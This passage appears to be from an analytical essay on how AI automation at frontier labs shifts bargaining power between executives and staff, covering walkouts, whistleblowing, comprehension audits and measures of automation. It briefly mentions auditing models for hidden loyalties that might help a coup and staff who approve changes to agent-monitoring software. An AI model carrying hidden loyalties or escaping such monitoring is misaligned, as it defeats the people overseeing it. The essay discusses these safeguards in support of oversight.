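The logic is sound, but its strongest form requires AI that can do every essential job reliably, which the agents of 2026 could not do. The AI might also refuse illegal orders, which is part of what a conscientious employee does. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that won't assist a coup, and to audit them for hidden loyalties. However, a company's leaders have more control over its models' training than over its employees' consciences, so outsiders would have to check that the models really would refuse.

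A chief executive would not always be freer if staff lost the power to threaten a walkout. If AI agents could have kept OpenAI running in November 2023, the directors who had dismissed Altman would have had much less to fear from a walkout and might have refused to reinstate him. But they would also have needed control of the agents, which a chief executive is usually better placed to have than a part-time board.

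### Why a few people may become more powerful

When AI speeds up most of a job, the remaining human work determines how long the job takes. If agents finish 90 days of a 100-day project almost instantly, the project still takes the 10 days of human work. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Employees who are unusually good at those tasks therefore become harder for a company to lose.

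Suppose, as in the example about counteroffers, that a walkout by all 100 of the lab's employees would cost it 40, and that ten of them account for 25 of that. AI can replace four-fifths of what the other 90 contribute, but it can't replace the ten. A walkout by the 90 would then cost 3 instead of 15. Leaders can ignore that threat, because a concession would cost them 10. A walkout by the ten would still cost 25, so leaders should make the concession if they see more than a 40% chance of it.

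Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. Kahn (2026) reported that the loss of a few senior people in June led some to question whether Google DeepMind could stay at the forefront, though its models had already slipped down the rankings. In October, when AI was writing most of the labs' code, Curi still found the best researchers "in extraordinarily short supply".

Ten people can organise more easily than 770 because they can meet in one room, but leaders can also more easily buy them off or choose them for their loyalty. The ten are likely to be rich, senior and close to the executives, and they may not want what other employees want.

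Some employees may also matter because of what they can authorise, such as a large training run or a change to the software that monitors agents. They have more power if they stay and refuse approval than if they resign, because the company's leaders can give a departing employee's access to a more willing colleague.

For everyone else, working with agents may make it harder to organise. An Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, each creating "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", but now they ask Claude. At OpenAI, fewer researchers attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. People who barely know their colleagues have less reason to trust them to walk out too. This is speculative, since nobody has measured the ties between colleagues.

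### What departing staff can still reveal

Even if losing the departing staff's work costs the leaders only 8, those staff may reveal something that costs another 15 in lost customers and new regulation. *L* is then 23, and the leaders should make the concession, which costs 10, if they think a walkout is more than 43% likely.

Outsiders may depend more on staff for information as labs do more with models they never release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Customers and most independent researchers can't test such a model. Company reporting has also had gaps. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting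 serious incidents (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

But a smaller staff means fewer potential witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about a serious problem independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99% if 1,000 people know, but only about 10% if 20 know.

Employees also have to understand the work to notice that something is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. Selsam barely looked at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also found that, in the open-source AI projects they studied, by June 2026 human reviewers left about a third as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had left on code in early 2024. Open-source projects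 may differ from the labs, and fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code, but Selsam's account suggests a similar problem inside OpenAI.

One proposed remedy is "comprehension audits". Independent examiners would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain the important parts, work on it would stop until somebody could. No lab has tried this yet. The audits are meant to improve safety, but they would also keep employees able to recognise a problem worth reporting and require leaders to keep enough people who understood the work.

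### The closing window

Axios reported in July 2026 that some researchers think they have less and less time left in which their expertise commands a premium, and worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. Axios did not say how many. Their worry seems to be mostly about money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even clients with a lot of equity often ask, "What if that changes?" People who expect their value to fall have a reason to take the best offer now, which may make them less willing to risk their jobs over a company's conduct.

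Employees may not have long to use the threat to leave. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A researcher who joined a lab in December 2026 with a four-year grant would not finish vesting until December 2030. If they wait until then to object, the lab's leaders may no longer need them.

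Progress could also be slower or less even than Clark expects. Anthropic acknowledges that good research judgement may not come from larger models and more data, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow AI development, though it considers a stall unlikely. Agents might take over coding in two years but still need people to choose research directions for another ten years. Engineers would then lose most of their leverage long before research leaders did.

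Staff who expect to lose power have reason to seek concessions that leaders can't easily withdraw. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made a similar argument about nineteenth-century Europe in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Elites who faced a temporary threat of revolution could promise higher public spending, but the poor had no reason to believe the promise would outlast the threat. Giving them the vote was more convincing because it was harder to take back. For lab employees, a seat on the board or a legal right for outside auditors to publish their findings would be worth more than a promise about the next model. Leaders who expect staff to lose power have an incentive to delay, for instance by setting up a committee.

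### How to tell whether staff are losing power

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation, several of which would help to show whether AI is replacing researchers or making them more valuable:

- **The number of researchers.** If a lab's research grows while its staff shrinks, AI is probably replacing people. Anthropic's research and engineering staff were still growing quickly in 2026.
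- **The share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital.** A rising share could mean that machines are replacing people, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive.
- **How researchers spend their time.** If they spend it correcting agents and choosing experiments, the lab still needs them. If they approve work without reading it, the lab may need them only on paper.
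- **What AI may do without permission.** A list of the actions that agents can take alone, and of the important decisions that AI makes, would show where a person can still refuse.

None of these directly measures *L*. A better test would be to see what happens to a project when someone leaves unexpectedly. If losing a senior researcher delayed similar projects by three months in 2024 and by one week in 2027, *L* would have fallen for senior researchers. Comparing the delays for senior and junior researchers would show whether power is becoming concentrated. Retention pay would also show this if labs offered much more to their top ten researchers and less to everyone else.

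The companies hold most of this data, and some of it is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing certain measures only with auditors or government officials. Employees also have an interest in seeing the data, because leaders who want to discourage a walkout have reason to exaggerate how easily AI could replace their staff. Without good figures, employees can't tell whether such claims are true.
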